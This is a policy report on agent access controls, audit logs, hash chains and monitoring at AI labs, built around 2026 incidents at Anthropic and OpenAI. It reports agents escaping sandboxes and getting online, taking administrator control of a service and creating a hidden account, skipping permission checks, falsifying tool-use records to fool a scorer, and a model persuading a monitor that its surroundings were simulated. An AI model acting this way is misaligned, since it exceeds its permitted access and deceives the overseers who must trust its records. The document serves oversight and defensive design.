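| To a model with reduced safeguards | Anthropic vets outside users; neither company names an approver for staff | Exchanges that classifiers flag, unless someone has switched the classifiers off | Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports, when it uses them |
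| An agent's own access | Not stated publicly | Most agent use at Anthropic; OpenAI aims to monitor every workload with tools | METR, on one short visit to each company |

Both companies may have stricter internal rules. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of approvers would help an attacker decide whom to deceive. But a lab could disclose, without naming anyone, that two people outside the team must approve a new connection. Anthropic already publishes this level of detail about how it protects its model weights.

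### The industry's brief on agents

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published its brief on agents in June 2026, about seven weeks before the summer's incidents became public. Unlike most of the frameworks, the brief directly addresses what agents can access. It recommends sandboxes, least privilege and limits on network traffic that an agent can't bypass through argument. It also acknowledges that agents working inside an organisation can be insider threats, a term it defines to include unintentional harm.

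A useful idea for deciding on an agent's permissions is the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's term for access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three is much easier to exploit, because an attacker can hide an instruction in a web page or an email and the agent may send out the data. In 2025, Meta published a proposed rule that an agent should never have all three at once.

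Different people at a lab could easily supply the three parts of a risky combination. A researcher might let an agent read proprietary code. Months later, another team connects it to a feed of outside bug reports, and an engineer then opens a network route so that it can download software. Each change looks modest, and the engineer may not know about the other two. An approval system would therefore need to show the approver everything the agent can already reach, not only the latest request. Restricting the combination has a drawback, because many useful research agents need all three parts.

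The brief gives less guidance on responsibility. It divides the work among developers, companies that deploy agents, tool suppliers, outside services and users, with users granting and revoking permissions. But inside a lab, one company fills most of those roles and the user is an employee. The brief doesn't address which employees may grant which permissions. It says agents might in future produce records of each action's inputs, reasons and approvals. It also warns that people may click through approvals, creating an illusion of oversight. The Forum calls the brief preliminary, and it doesn't bind Forum members.

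### The reforms of 2026

The incidents of 2026 led to more specific rules than those in the frameworks. Anthropic described its changes in a post on August 31, though many had begun in April. It cut standing access to weights and customer data, which mainly adds protection against theft. Two other changes apply more directly to agents. Computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default, and internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate.

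If a network blocks traffic by default, somebody has to open a route before an agent can reach the internet, and another person can review that decision. On an open network, an agent gets access whenever somebody forgets to remove it. Requiring services to identify themselves should make it harder for an agent to go through one service to reach another unnoticed. Anthropic also retired some shared internal services, the kind of system that OpenAI's agents used as a message board.

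Anthropic has added a classifier to its internal tests that looks for a model probing its sandbox or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. A similar classifier now covers some of its training environments, though others were still paused in August, pending manual review or an updated classifier. The monitoring that missed the earlier incidents could not stop an agent during a run.

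In August, Anthropic was still building controls against running agents with weaker safeguards, and these controls are meant only to prevent accidents. A control might make the safer settings the default or ask for confirmation before removing them. Either would have helped the employee whose sub-agents skipped their permission checks, but an employee who wants a less restricted agent would confirm. Stopping that employee would require a second approver or a limit the employee can't change, and Anthropic hasn't announced either for this purpose.

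Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Sandboxes have no internet access by default, and the evaluator checks this before every evaluation.
- The keys for using the model stay outside the sandbox.
- The model first tries to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Each prompt tells the model what it may target and which networks it may use.
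- A monitor watches each run live and ends it if the model goes beyond its permitted scope.

The check before each evaluation addresses the failure at Irregular. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. When a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes too far. This gives the two organisations a reason to agree on internet access beforehand, though Anthropic doesn't say who makes the final decision.

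OpenAI applies stricter rules to its riskiest work. It bars high-risk workloads from direct or indirect internet access and requires untrusted model-written code to run inside virtual machines, which imitate separate computers. Two independent sets of network controls surround that code, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster, so the second should still hold if agents defeat the first, as they did in July. OpenAI is also replacing or restricting the supporting services that these workloads can reach, and extending its monitoring to the systems where staff manage accounts and permissions. This added monitoring could reveal improper expansions of permissions by people as well as by agents.

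Only workloads without the high-risk label can get live web pages, so access depends partly on how staff classify each workload. OpenAI's plan doesn't specify who applies the label or who decides whether a workload without it gets live pages. A researcher who could choose the label would in effect be choosing the agent's network access, and would have a reason to prefer the lower-risk classification. A lab could avoid this by treating every workload as high-risk until someone outside the team agrees that it isn't.

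Both companies describe their reforms as partly unfinished, and both announced them outside their main frameworks. Anthropic's policy predates its July disclosures and includes none of these network rules. But it requires the company to follow the precautions in its Risk Reports or disclose departures from them, so the next report, due by mid-February 2027, could strengthen the reforms by including them. Without a requirement like that, a company could quietly relax a network rule once memory of the incidents fades.

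### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lets companies show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, though the Act still applies to it.

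The Code's security measures resemble the labs' frameworks. Signatories must set a security goal that covers insiders, and most of the detailed measures protect the weights of unreleased models, for instance by encrypting them and limiting who can access them. The Code goes further than RAND's levels by treating a model as a possible insider that might try to copy itself out or sabotage the company's work. Its remedies include sandboxing. These measures for containing a model are probably the closest any of these laws and codes comes to regulating an agent's access, but they don't specify which employees may loosen the restrictions.

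According to Charnock and colleagues, signatories must also ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". An evaluator can meet that requirement by testing a model through an ordinary connection from outside the lab. The test may show that the model is good at finding unguarded credentials, but not whether the lab's own agents can reach any.

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework has to cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company, and how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including risks from models that get around oversight. The law treats weights and internal use separately, which many of the labs' documents don't. But it requires developers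 to describe their approach without prescribing one, so a developer can comply without naming anyone who approves an agent's permissions.

The words "comply with" in SB 53 give a lab's published framework legal force. If the framework required two people to approve any exemption from monitoring, and one executive then exempted an agent without a second approval, the lab would be breaking the law as well as its own policy. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for these companies, though the publicity might hurt them more. The rule also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague. Anthropic says it handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents, so a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't automatically become a legal duty.

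As Charnock and colleagues note, SB 53 also requires developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of whether using their own models internally could cause a catastrophe. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Officials could learn from these summaries how a lab uses its agents, but the law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. None of the incidents of 2026 is known to have come close to that threshold. A lab could carelessly expand its models' permissions many times and reasonably leave most of those expansions out of its summaries, unless it judged that they made a catastrophe more likely.

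Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". Charnock and colleagues count it among the regulatory requirements for third-party evaluation. The audit is stronger than Anthropic's own yearly review in one respect, since a company can drop a voluntary review by changing its policy. However, agents can do serious damage within hours, and the audits are a year apart.

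How much an auditor can find depends on how specific the lab's promises are in its framework. If the lab promises only "appropriate access controls", the auditor can confirm that it has some. If it promises that two people outside the team will approve every internet connection for an agent without safeguards, the auditor can pick twenty connections and check that each has both approvals.

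## Audit trails

An auditor can check a lab's approvals only if the lab recorded them. An audit trail is a lasting record of who changed or used which access, when, and with whose approval. A good one lets a lab work out how an agent got its access, and may deter employees from secretly expanding that access. When a sub-agent deleted jobs on Anthropic's cluster, the company couldn't confirm why, because its logging didn't cover the employee who had started the work.

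### Three kinds of record

Suppose an engineer gets approval for an agent to download software packages from a public registry. The approval system records the permission change. When the agent connects to the registry, the firewall records that use, with the time and address. The software that runs the agent saves a transcript of the agent's instructions, written reasoning, commands and results.

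An investigator needs the permission record, the firewall's record and the agent's transcript. The permission record shows what the agent was allowed to do but not whether it did so. The firewall's record shows the connection but not who approved it, and the transcript may show why the agent sought it. If the agent gets online through a flaw in another service, there will be no permission record. According to a draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, existing audit systems often capture isolated events without showing who delegated a task or how the authorisation changed. The simplest way to connect the records is to give each request a number and copy it into all of them.

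A log of changes can also omit access that was there from the start. Nobody changed a setting to put Irregular's test machines online, so the log could have been empty. A lab can close this gap by recording everything that every new environment can reach on its first day as a change from no access.

### What to record when a permission changes

The table shows how a lab might record the engineer's request. The details are invented.

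| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | No. 4417, approved at 13:58 on 10 November |
| Requester | R. Novak, data infrastructure |
| Approver | T. Osei, network security, signed in with a physical key |
| Agent | pipeline-repair-07, running model build 312 |
| Resource | The public package registry |
| Scope | Download only |
| Reason | The lab's internal copy lacks two packages that the repair needs |
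| Expiry | 18:00 the same day |
| Prior state | No internet access |

When someone gives a model internet access, the log entry should record the prior state, which shows how large the change was and what to restore if something goes wrong. It should also record the model build, because a more capable model can do more with the same connection. The scope has to be exact, because nobody could tell later from an entry reading only "internet access" whether an upload was within the approval. When the connection closes, the system should add another entry with the time and the cause.

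These fields might have shortened the eleven months that Anthropic's classifiers were off on its human-feedback platforms. With an expiry date, someone would have had to renew the setting, and the resource field would have listed platforms that outside workers used.

Draft standards for agents concentrate on recording how permissions are used. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) give a minimum list of contents for each audit event, which includes the agent, the person or system it acts for, the resource, the requested action, the decision and the time. The list also covers withdrawals of access and their causes, but not the approver, the expiry date or the prior state. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft, and one of its six authors works at OpenAI. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, point out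 that the adopted version also omits details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. Without the recipient, nobody can check whether an approval covered that email.

### Who acted

A log entry usually names an account, which several people or agents may share. OpenAI's workloads shared a credential for its package service, so the credential alone couldn't show which agent had done what. Kasselman and colleagues advise against identifying agents by fixed API keys, partly because such keys "do not convey identity".

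An agent that runs under a researcher's name creates a more misleading record, because the entry names a specific person who may have done nothing. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a company's mail system shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's own log lists three. These records don't show whether the agent sent the fourth without logging it, the log lost an entry, or a person used the account.

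*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends replacing impersonation, where a service can identify only the user, with delegation, where the agent's credential names both the agent and the user who authorized it. Every service the agent contacts can then record both.

Microsoft has used a version of this in the systems that run its cloud network. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a "compound identity" made of the user's token, the agent's own identity and the context, such as the incident the agent is working on. The agent can do only what all three allow. Each action leaves a record that links the agent to the person who delegated the work.

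Over eight months, the system served 123 people and more than 20 agents. Malik and colleagues report that it blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges and that no unauthorised changes occurred. It wrongly refused only 0.3% of legitimate operations. Checks took about three milliseconds on average, so speed is a weak reason not to have such a system.

The absence of unauthorised changes is less impressive than it sounds, because agents couldn't change core systems or network devices at all and had to pass any repair to a workflow that people had written and tested beforehand. The count also leaves out any unauthorised change that nobody recognised as one, and the paper's authors all work for Microsoft. The paper's summary mentions thousands of operations a day by agents and workflows together, but its table gives only 450 for the agents.

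A lab would find much of this design hard to copy. Labs run far more agents, many of them writing code, and nobody can prepare a tested workflow for every step of a research project. The design requires the responsible person to have an active session, which Malik and colleagues admit is awkward for work outside office hours. They also say it doesn't fully handle agents that act on one another's output, which is common at labs. But a lab could adopt the double identity without the other restrictions, and its records would then at least distinguish the researcher's actions from the agent's.

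Each running agent also needs its own identity. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that hundreds of copies of an agent can present the same credential. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a proposal from an Anthropic employee, gives each agent an identifier that the platform never reuses, so an old log entry can't later appear to refer to a different agent. Sub-agents need separate log entries too. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, notes that a summary such as "the agent decided X" hides which agent acted and on whose authority.

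The person responsible for an agent may also change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some agents outlast the session of the user who authorised them, and calls for clear policies on whether the agents' credentials then expire, pass to someone else or need fresh authorisation. A lab faces the same problem when an employee leaves and their agents keep running.

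Even a perfect identity system only establishes which agent acted and who was responsible for it. *AI Identity* notes that a valid credential doesn't prove the agent is doing what that person wanted, because the agent may be following instructions that an attacker hid in a document.

### How a hash chain protects a log

Anyone who can edit a log can change these names afterwards. A common defence is a hash chain. It uses short fingerprints like the digest that protects an approval request, except that the hash function, H, computes each one from both the latest entry and the fingerprint before it:

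*link* = H(*previous link*, *entry*)

A toy version turns each entry into a number, adds seven times the previous link, and keeps the last two digits as the new link. The right-hand column shows what happens if someone later alters the first entry, changing its number from 12 to 13.

| Entry | Number | Original link | Link after the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer requests a connection | 12 | 12 | 13 |
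| Second person approves it | 45 | 29 | 36 |
| System opens it | 30 | 33 | 82 |

Altering an entry in a hash-chained log changes what every later link should be, even if the later entries are untouched. If the log still contains the old links, anyone who recomputes the chain will find that they don't match the recomputed ones. These logs use hash functions such as SHA-256, for which it is practically impossible to find a different entry with the same hash.

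However, an administrator who controls the whole log can alter the first entry and recompute every link. The new chain of 13, 36 and 82 is consistent, and only someone who kept a copy of the original final link, 33, could tell that the log had been altered. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an access system for agents, therefore lets operators store the latest link somewhere else. An administrator can still rewrite anything recorded since the last outside copy, so *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots, suggests that high-risk systems could make a new copy after every privileged action.

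*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that even a log that only accepts new entries requires trust in its operator if the same organisation controls everything around it. A copy of the log held by another team protects against a dishonest engineer, but someone outside the company would have to hold a copy to protect against the chief executive.

A hash chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the system in the example never records the approval, the chain contains just 12 and 14 and passes every check. The chain can't stop the system from recording something false either. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested both problems in *Hearsay* by altering a harness, the software that runs an agent and writes its transcript. The altered harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. The harness's own hash chain passed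 as valid in all 28.

### Missing and falsified transcripts

Records can be incomplete even if nobody tampers with them. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left out some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 ordinary runs with one model. When the harness rejected a reply, for example because it contained several calls at once, it recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, yet the transcripts looked complete. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

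The best evidence from inside a lab comes from Wijk and colleagues, who reviewed about 1,300 transcripts from the period of the attack on Hugging Face. They estimate that the transcripts captured just over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. Some activity was missing because the agents' environments had reset, and some transcripts appeared to end early. At least 96 transcripts, or more than 7%, contained falsified records of tool use, in which the recorded actions or results differed from the real ones.

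All the falsifications Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. But they couldn't rule out subtler falsifications, and they had relied on AI agents to read most of the material. The copy of the message board was also open to doubt, because OpenAI made it after agents had gained administrator control of the cluster that hosted the board. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the contents much.

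Losing a tenth of the activity is tolerable for describing what hundreds of agents did, but much less so for finding out how one agent got its access, because the missing part may include the action that matters. The transcripts also didn't give times for individual actions, which had to be reconstructed approximately. A lab without these times would struggle to match an agent's command to an entry in a firewall log.

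Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a transcript has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 transcripts and tested whether models and people could identify the altered copies. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. People judging in groups of three identified 37% of the altered copies.

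Checking transcripts against a second record worked far better than relying on readers. In a further test, Dai and colleagues used a system outside the harness to log the harness's traffic with the model and the programs it started. Comparing the two records mechanically caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered transcripts. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the method may do less well on a lab's long research runs. It also assumes that whoever runs the second system is honest.

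### Which records need an independent writer

Records of how permissions are changed and used should therefore come from systems outside the control of both the agent and the person requesting access. The service that changes a permission should write the entry as it makes the change, and take the approver's name from the approver's own sign-in. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent emailed a file to a press address after its chat window logged a user's confirmation, but the company's authorisation server held no approval for the email, and the agent's own record of a click doesn't count as one.

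The firewall, database or other service that carries out an action is the best place to record the use of a permission. Zhou and Zhang describe designs in which an intermediary holds the credential, checks the user's approval and performs the operation on the agent's behalf. The intermediary could also log each use, since the agent can't use the credential without it.

The harness can keep writing the transcript, which is often the only account of an agent's reasoning. But the servers that run the model should keep their own copy of its inputs and outputs, and the machine should record which programs ran. In the *Hearsay* tests, one model's supplier had its own copies of all 708 calls to that model, and they matched the second record exactly. A lab that uses its own model has no outside supplier, so the same management may control all the copies.

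To check that two people approved every internet connection, an auditor should pick a sample of connections from the firewall's log and look for the matching approvals, because the approval log lists only connections that somebody approved. Zhao and colleagues borrow this method from financial auditing and prove a general result about it. One unapproved connection disproves the lab's claim if the approval log is complete, but approved connections can't confirm the claim, however many there are, without an independent record of every connection. If the lab has lost the approval log for the hour when a connection was made, the auditor should report a record-keeping failure instead of assuming that nobody approved the connection.

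The law doesn't settle who should write these records. According to Zhao and colleagues, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, starting in December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, but it doesn't specify which records would prove a particular claim. Most of the agents that labs use for their own research probably won't count as high-risk.

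### Staff privacy and research secrets

Full logging has drawbacks for employees. A researcher's conversations with an agent may contain half-formed ideas, embarrassing mistakes or complaints about a manager. If managers can read all of it, people may move their work to tools that the lab doesn't log, which would leave gaps in the audit trail. An employee who asks an agent how to report a safety concern has even more reason to worry about who reads the transcript.

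This objection is strongest for transcripts and weakest for permission changes. An entry showing that an engineer opened a network connection records an official act and contains little private information. A lab can keep those entries in full and limit who may read transcripts and for what purpose. For records of use, Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping only the fields needed to check a claim and limiting access and retention. Kasselman and colleagues advise services to log a token's identifier or fingerprint instead of the token itself. This also improves security, because an agent could use any working credentials it found in a log.

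Deleting old material is harder to reconcile with an audit. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the sensitive contents of each entry and later makes them unrecoverable, while keeping the decision and its link in the chain, so the lab can still prove that the decision was made. But investigators may need the erased details much later than anyone expects. If Anthropic had erased its transcripts after six months, it might never have learned of the break-in that its model carried out in January 2026.

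Labs also want to protect their research. A complete set of transcripts would reveal a lot about how a company trains its models, so each additional reader is a risk. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues read unredacted transcripts but publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and it removed some details of how it had trained the main model. Wijk and colleagues judged that, apart from the redactions noted in their report, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. Outsiders can therefore check sensitive records without publishing them in full.

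Charnock and colleagues suggest having evaluators work on the lab's premises and devices, screening what they take away, and making them wait before joining a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners must already wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised. Permission records should be easier to share than transcripts because they contain far less information about the research. A lab could also replace the names of secret projects with codes.

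Neither privacy nor secrecy justifies leaving one person's agents out of the logs entirely. A lab can encrypt the transcripts of a chief scientist's agents, require two people to open them, and still record every permission the agents receive.

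## Detecting improper expansions

To detect an improper expansion, someone has to compare the lab's records, even complete ones, with what the lab meant to allow. An expansion is improper if nobody with the power to approve it did so, or if it goes further than they approved. Most methods detect mismatches between access and approval, so they won't find a grant that two people approved but shouldn't have.

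### Comparing approved access with effective access

The most direct method is to list everything an agent can reach and look for an approval for each item. Policy-checking software can do this every night using the lab's firewall rules, account roles and credentials. If an agent could still reach a package registry at midnight, six hours after its permission expired, the software would flag that access. It would also flag an environment that had internet access from its first day, which a log of changes can miss. But the software needs the environment's settings, and Irregular's test machines weren't part of Anthropic's own systems.

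The software follows only the routes that its designers have described. If engineers add web fetching to a document summariser and nobody updates the software, the nightly report will still show no internet access. The software also can't account for undiscovered flaws. OpenAI's agents got online through flaws in a package service whose settings would probably have passed such a check.

A live test depends less on anyone's description of the system. Before a run, a harmless program in the agent's environment uses the agent's credentials to try things the agent shouldn't be able to do, such as loading a public web page or signing in as an administrator. If any attempt works, the run doesn't start. Anthropic concluded in July 2026 that checking every internet path before its cybersecurity tests would have helped reveal the open connections sooner.

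A test that only tries to load one web page would have missed the indirect route that agents found at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues suggest a harder test, in which capable models try to escape from the sandboxes the lab actually uses. Testers would also check whether an agent that takes over a supporting service can reach the internet from there, and how long an escape goes unnoticed. The result depends on the model used for testing, since a weaker model may fail to escape a sandbox that the lab's newest model could leave easily. The lab has no stronger model to test the sandbox before the newest one runs in it.

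A test before the run also shows only what was possible at that moment. Agents can work for many hours, and someone could open a route an hour after a clean test. Repeating the simple checks every few minutes would take very few resources.

### Alerts on identity, network and logging settings

Some changes are worth an immediate alert because they make other expansions possible or hide them. These changes include new administrator accounts, edits to the list of approvers, new network routes and exemptions from monitoring.

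On June 26, an agent with administrator control of OpenAI's package service created a permanent user account on it. Over the next eight days, agents installed plug-ins that let them run commands on the service. OpenAI's responders found the account and the plug-ins on July 5, after the service had gone down. An alert on new accounts could have reached them nine days earlier, though they might not have acted on it, given how on-call staff handled the June 27 alert.

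Like audit records, such alerts need an independent source, because an administrator who can add an account can often also turn off the alert about it. One remedy is to treat missing records as suspicious. If a cluster starts 3,000 agent sessions in a day and the monitors receive records from only 2,940, someone should look for the other 60.

Counting sessions would also catch some gaps that involve no change to a shared setting, such as the mislabelled traffic and missing sub-agent calls that METR found at Anthropic. The servers that run the model are probably the best place to count, because an agent can't do much without calling them. The count would miss sessions on other machines if someone copied the model and ran it there.

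### Matching computing use to approved jobs

A copied model still needs processors, so a lab can look for computing use that no approved job explains. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that labs be able to detect agents egregiously misusing computing power by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering. One concern is an unauthorised internal deployment, in which agents use processors meant for experiments to study how to defeat the lab's monitors. The recommendation came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. The paper names some possible tools but doesn't show that any lab has a working system.

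Staff can compare the number of processors that approved jobs should be using with the number that are actually busy. Suppose approved jobs account for 9,400 of a cluster's 10,000 processors, but the hardware shows that 9,700 are busy. Staff then have to explain the extra 300. The cause may be ordinary, such as a finished job that never released its processors, or it may be a training run that nobody approved.

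Misuse within an approved job is harder to find. If a researcher has 500 processors for a week and can't predict the experiment's needs to within 10%, an agent could use 50 of them for something else without making the total look odd. Detecting this requires a record of which programs ran. Some expansions, such as opening a network connection or switching off a monitor, use almost no computing power, so they would never show up in figures for computing use.

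Labs also differ in how well they could detect improper expansions today. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's finding that developers vary in how thoroughly they track internal computing use, and consider unauthorised use particularly important because it could let an agent keep running, or run on a larger scale, without anyone knowing.

### Unusual behaviour by staff and agents

Behavioural monitoring looks for unusual activity, such as an engineer's first edit to the network policy or a request for data from an unrelated project. It would catch some stolen accounts, because a thief rarely uses an account the way its owner does. It is weaker against employees who misuse access they use every day, as most of the offenders in the CERT programme's study of financial firms did. A lot of innocent research activity also looks unusual, because people change projects and their agents run all night.

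For agents, the monitor is usually another model that reads transcripts. Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the three incidents it had disclosed in July. The table compares auto mode, which checks each action before it happens, with the monitor that reads transcripts afterwards.

| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Result from the later monitor |
|---|---|---|
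| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, or about 50% without the model's reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the model described the harm it had done |

Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the later monitor accepted the claim. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor fixed that case, but would have caused it to miss the research model's case, where the actions alone looked like an ordinary hacking exercise. In separate tests by METR, which Charnock and colleagues cite, access to an agent's reasoning raised average catch rates from 52% to 80%. A lab could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises a flag, but this would roughly double the cost and produce more false alarms.

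Anthropic's new monitors, which stop a run when a model probes its sandbox, caught the behaviour reliably. Anthropic already knew what these incidents looked like, so new kinds of misbehaviour would be a harder test. Reviewers can also miss a problem after it is flagged, because software summarises the flagged transcripts and people then read them. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic hasn't extensively evaluated these later stages. Anthropic also sometimes updates its filters without measuring how many real problems the new version misses.

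Monitors of this kind can detect an agent's excess access only when the agent uses it, which is a good reason to run the nightly comparison as well.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a lab makes 20,000 permission changes a month, of which 10 are improper. Its detector catches 90% of the improper changes and wrongly flags 2% of the proper ones. It will catch 9 improper changes but also flag about 400 proper ones, so only about one alert in 45 is real. This is the base-rate problem. When improper changes are rare, even a small error rate on the proper ones produces far more false alarms than real alerts.

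If each alert takes half an hour to check, the lab needs about 205 hours of review a month, which is more than one full-time job. The reviewers would also see dozens of harmless changes for every bad one. Anthropic's paid testers became much worse at spotting dangerous commands after approving a long run of harmless ones, and the same could easily happen to the lab's reviewers.

The lab can do much better by running the detector only on its 500 riskiest changes, such as new network routes and new rights to grant access. The table shows the result if those 500 include all 10 improper changes and if they include only 6.

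| Changes the detector checks | Improper changes caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 | 9 | About 400 | About 2% |
| 500, including all 10 improper ones | 9 | About 10 | About 48% |
| 500, including 6 of the 10 | 5 or 6 | About 10 | About 35% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. Narrowing the search helps because it removes 19,500 changes that the detector could misjudge.

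It also assumes that the lab knows in advance which changes are risky. In the bottom row, four improper changes never reach the detector, and its output would not show this. A malicious employee who knew the criteria would choose a change outside them, and honest staff can also get the criteria wrong.

The calculation also assumes that the 2% false-alarm rate still applies. Risky changes tend to look unusual even when they are proper, so the real rate could be higher. At 10%, the lab would get 49 false alarms instead of 10, which is still manageable.

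Checking a random sample of the other 19,500 changes would likely reveal widespread carelessness, but it would probably miss a few deliberate acts. If four of those changes are improper and staff review 200, the sample has only about a 4% chance of including at least one of the four. With the same numbers every month, the chance over a year would be about 39%.

### Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs

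In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in every 23,500. The review left out runs in which Anthropic did not believe Claude could have obtained access.

Anthropic used AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, among them. It had mistakenly left these runs out of the 141,006 it examined, so even a perfect search of those would have missed the incident.

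Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs, sub-agent logs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and sent 9.2 million to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

That is fairly good evidence that no similar incident remains in those transcripts. Finding the four known cases again was a useful check, though four is a small number and Anthropic knew what to look for. The first pass might also have missed an agent that got online through an internal service, if its transcript contained only internal addresses. Claude did the second review, and one of Anthropic's model-based monitors had already accepted Mythos 5's claim that nothing was real.

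Both searches were for models reaching the internet. They might not find an agent with too much access to Anthropic's own systems, or show who had granted that access.

### OpenAI's continuing review

OpenAI's search is larger, and its results are harder to count. By early October 2026, the company was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). It expected the review to take months.

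*OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) gives the best available count of incidents. One person briefed on the review estimated that OpenAI had found roughly two dozen by mid-September, and the number was still rising. By September 25, more than 15 incidents involving OpenAI's agents were public. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company disclosed six of these together on September 16.

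Other reports give much larger figures. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by September 26, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). One incident can affect many organisations, so this doesn't contradict the estimate of two dozen. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) cites unnamed sources who put the number of episodes under investigation in the tens of thousands. That figure covers Anthropic and outside researchers as well as OpenAI, and it includes failed attempts and some tests in which staff were trying to make a model misbehave.

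None of these numbers measures how often an employee had given a model too much access. But IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that some models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied". This suggests that at least some of the incidents began with a decision or oversight by staff.

Seetharaman and colleagues report that outside researchers, rather than OpenAI, found many of the incidents, and that in several cases the company didn't notice its agents' actions for months. Outsiders could find these incidents because the agents had left traces on other people's websites. An agent that stays inside the lab's network leaves no traces that outsiders can find.

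Reuters had earlier reported that OpenAI's lawyers discouraged the people investigating the Hugging Face attack from looking into other incidents. OpenAI denies this. Roughly 100 people took part in the investigation in some way, and they came across evidence of other incidents as they worked. If investigators can't follow such evidence, the final count of incidents will depend partly on where they were allowed to look.

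### Finding hazards before an incident

A lab can also look for weak points before anything goes wrong. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) borrows three methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. It applies them to a coding agent at a generic AI lab reconstructed from public documents.

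System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a way to examine a system's published plan to find out who is responsible for each task and how they learn whether it is working. Carlucci and colleagues found that the labs' documents described access controls, sandboxes and lists of permitted commands in some detail, but didn't identify who writes and updates the policies behind them. The documents also identified someone who could expand the use of a model, by allowing it temporarily before an audit, but nobody who could cut it back. The labs may have such people without mentioning them in public documents.

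Analysts use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to map who controls what, then work out how each action could cause harm if someone took it wrongly, too late or not at all. For example, an agent may be shut down too late because the security team recognises the danger but has to wait for a decision, or because the warning is stuck in a queue. In both cases, the agent does damage before it is shut down, even though no component has failed.

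Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to study how small, ordinary variations combine. In the study's main example, staff grant more and more permission exceptions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers as agents write more code. Each choice is reasonable, but the same pressures drive all of them, so the safeguards weaken together and a problem that gets past one is more likely to get past the rest. A new model can suddenly create a similar gap if staff designed the monitors for its predecessor.

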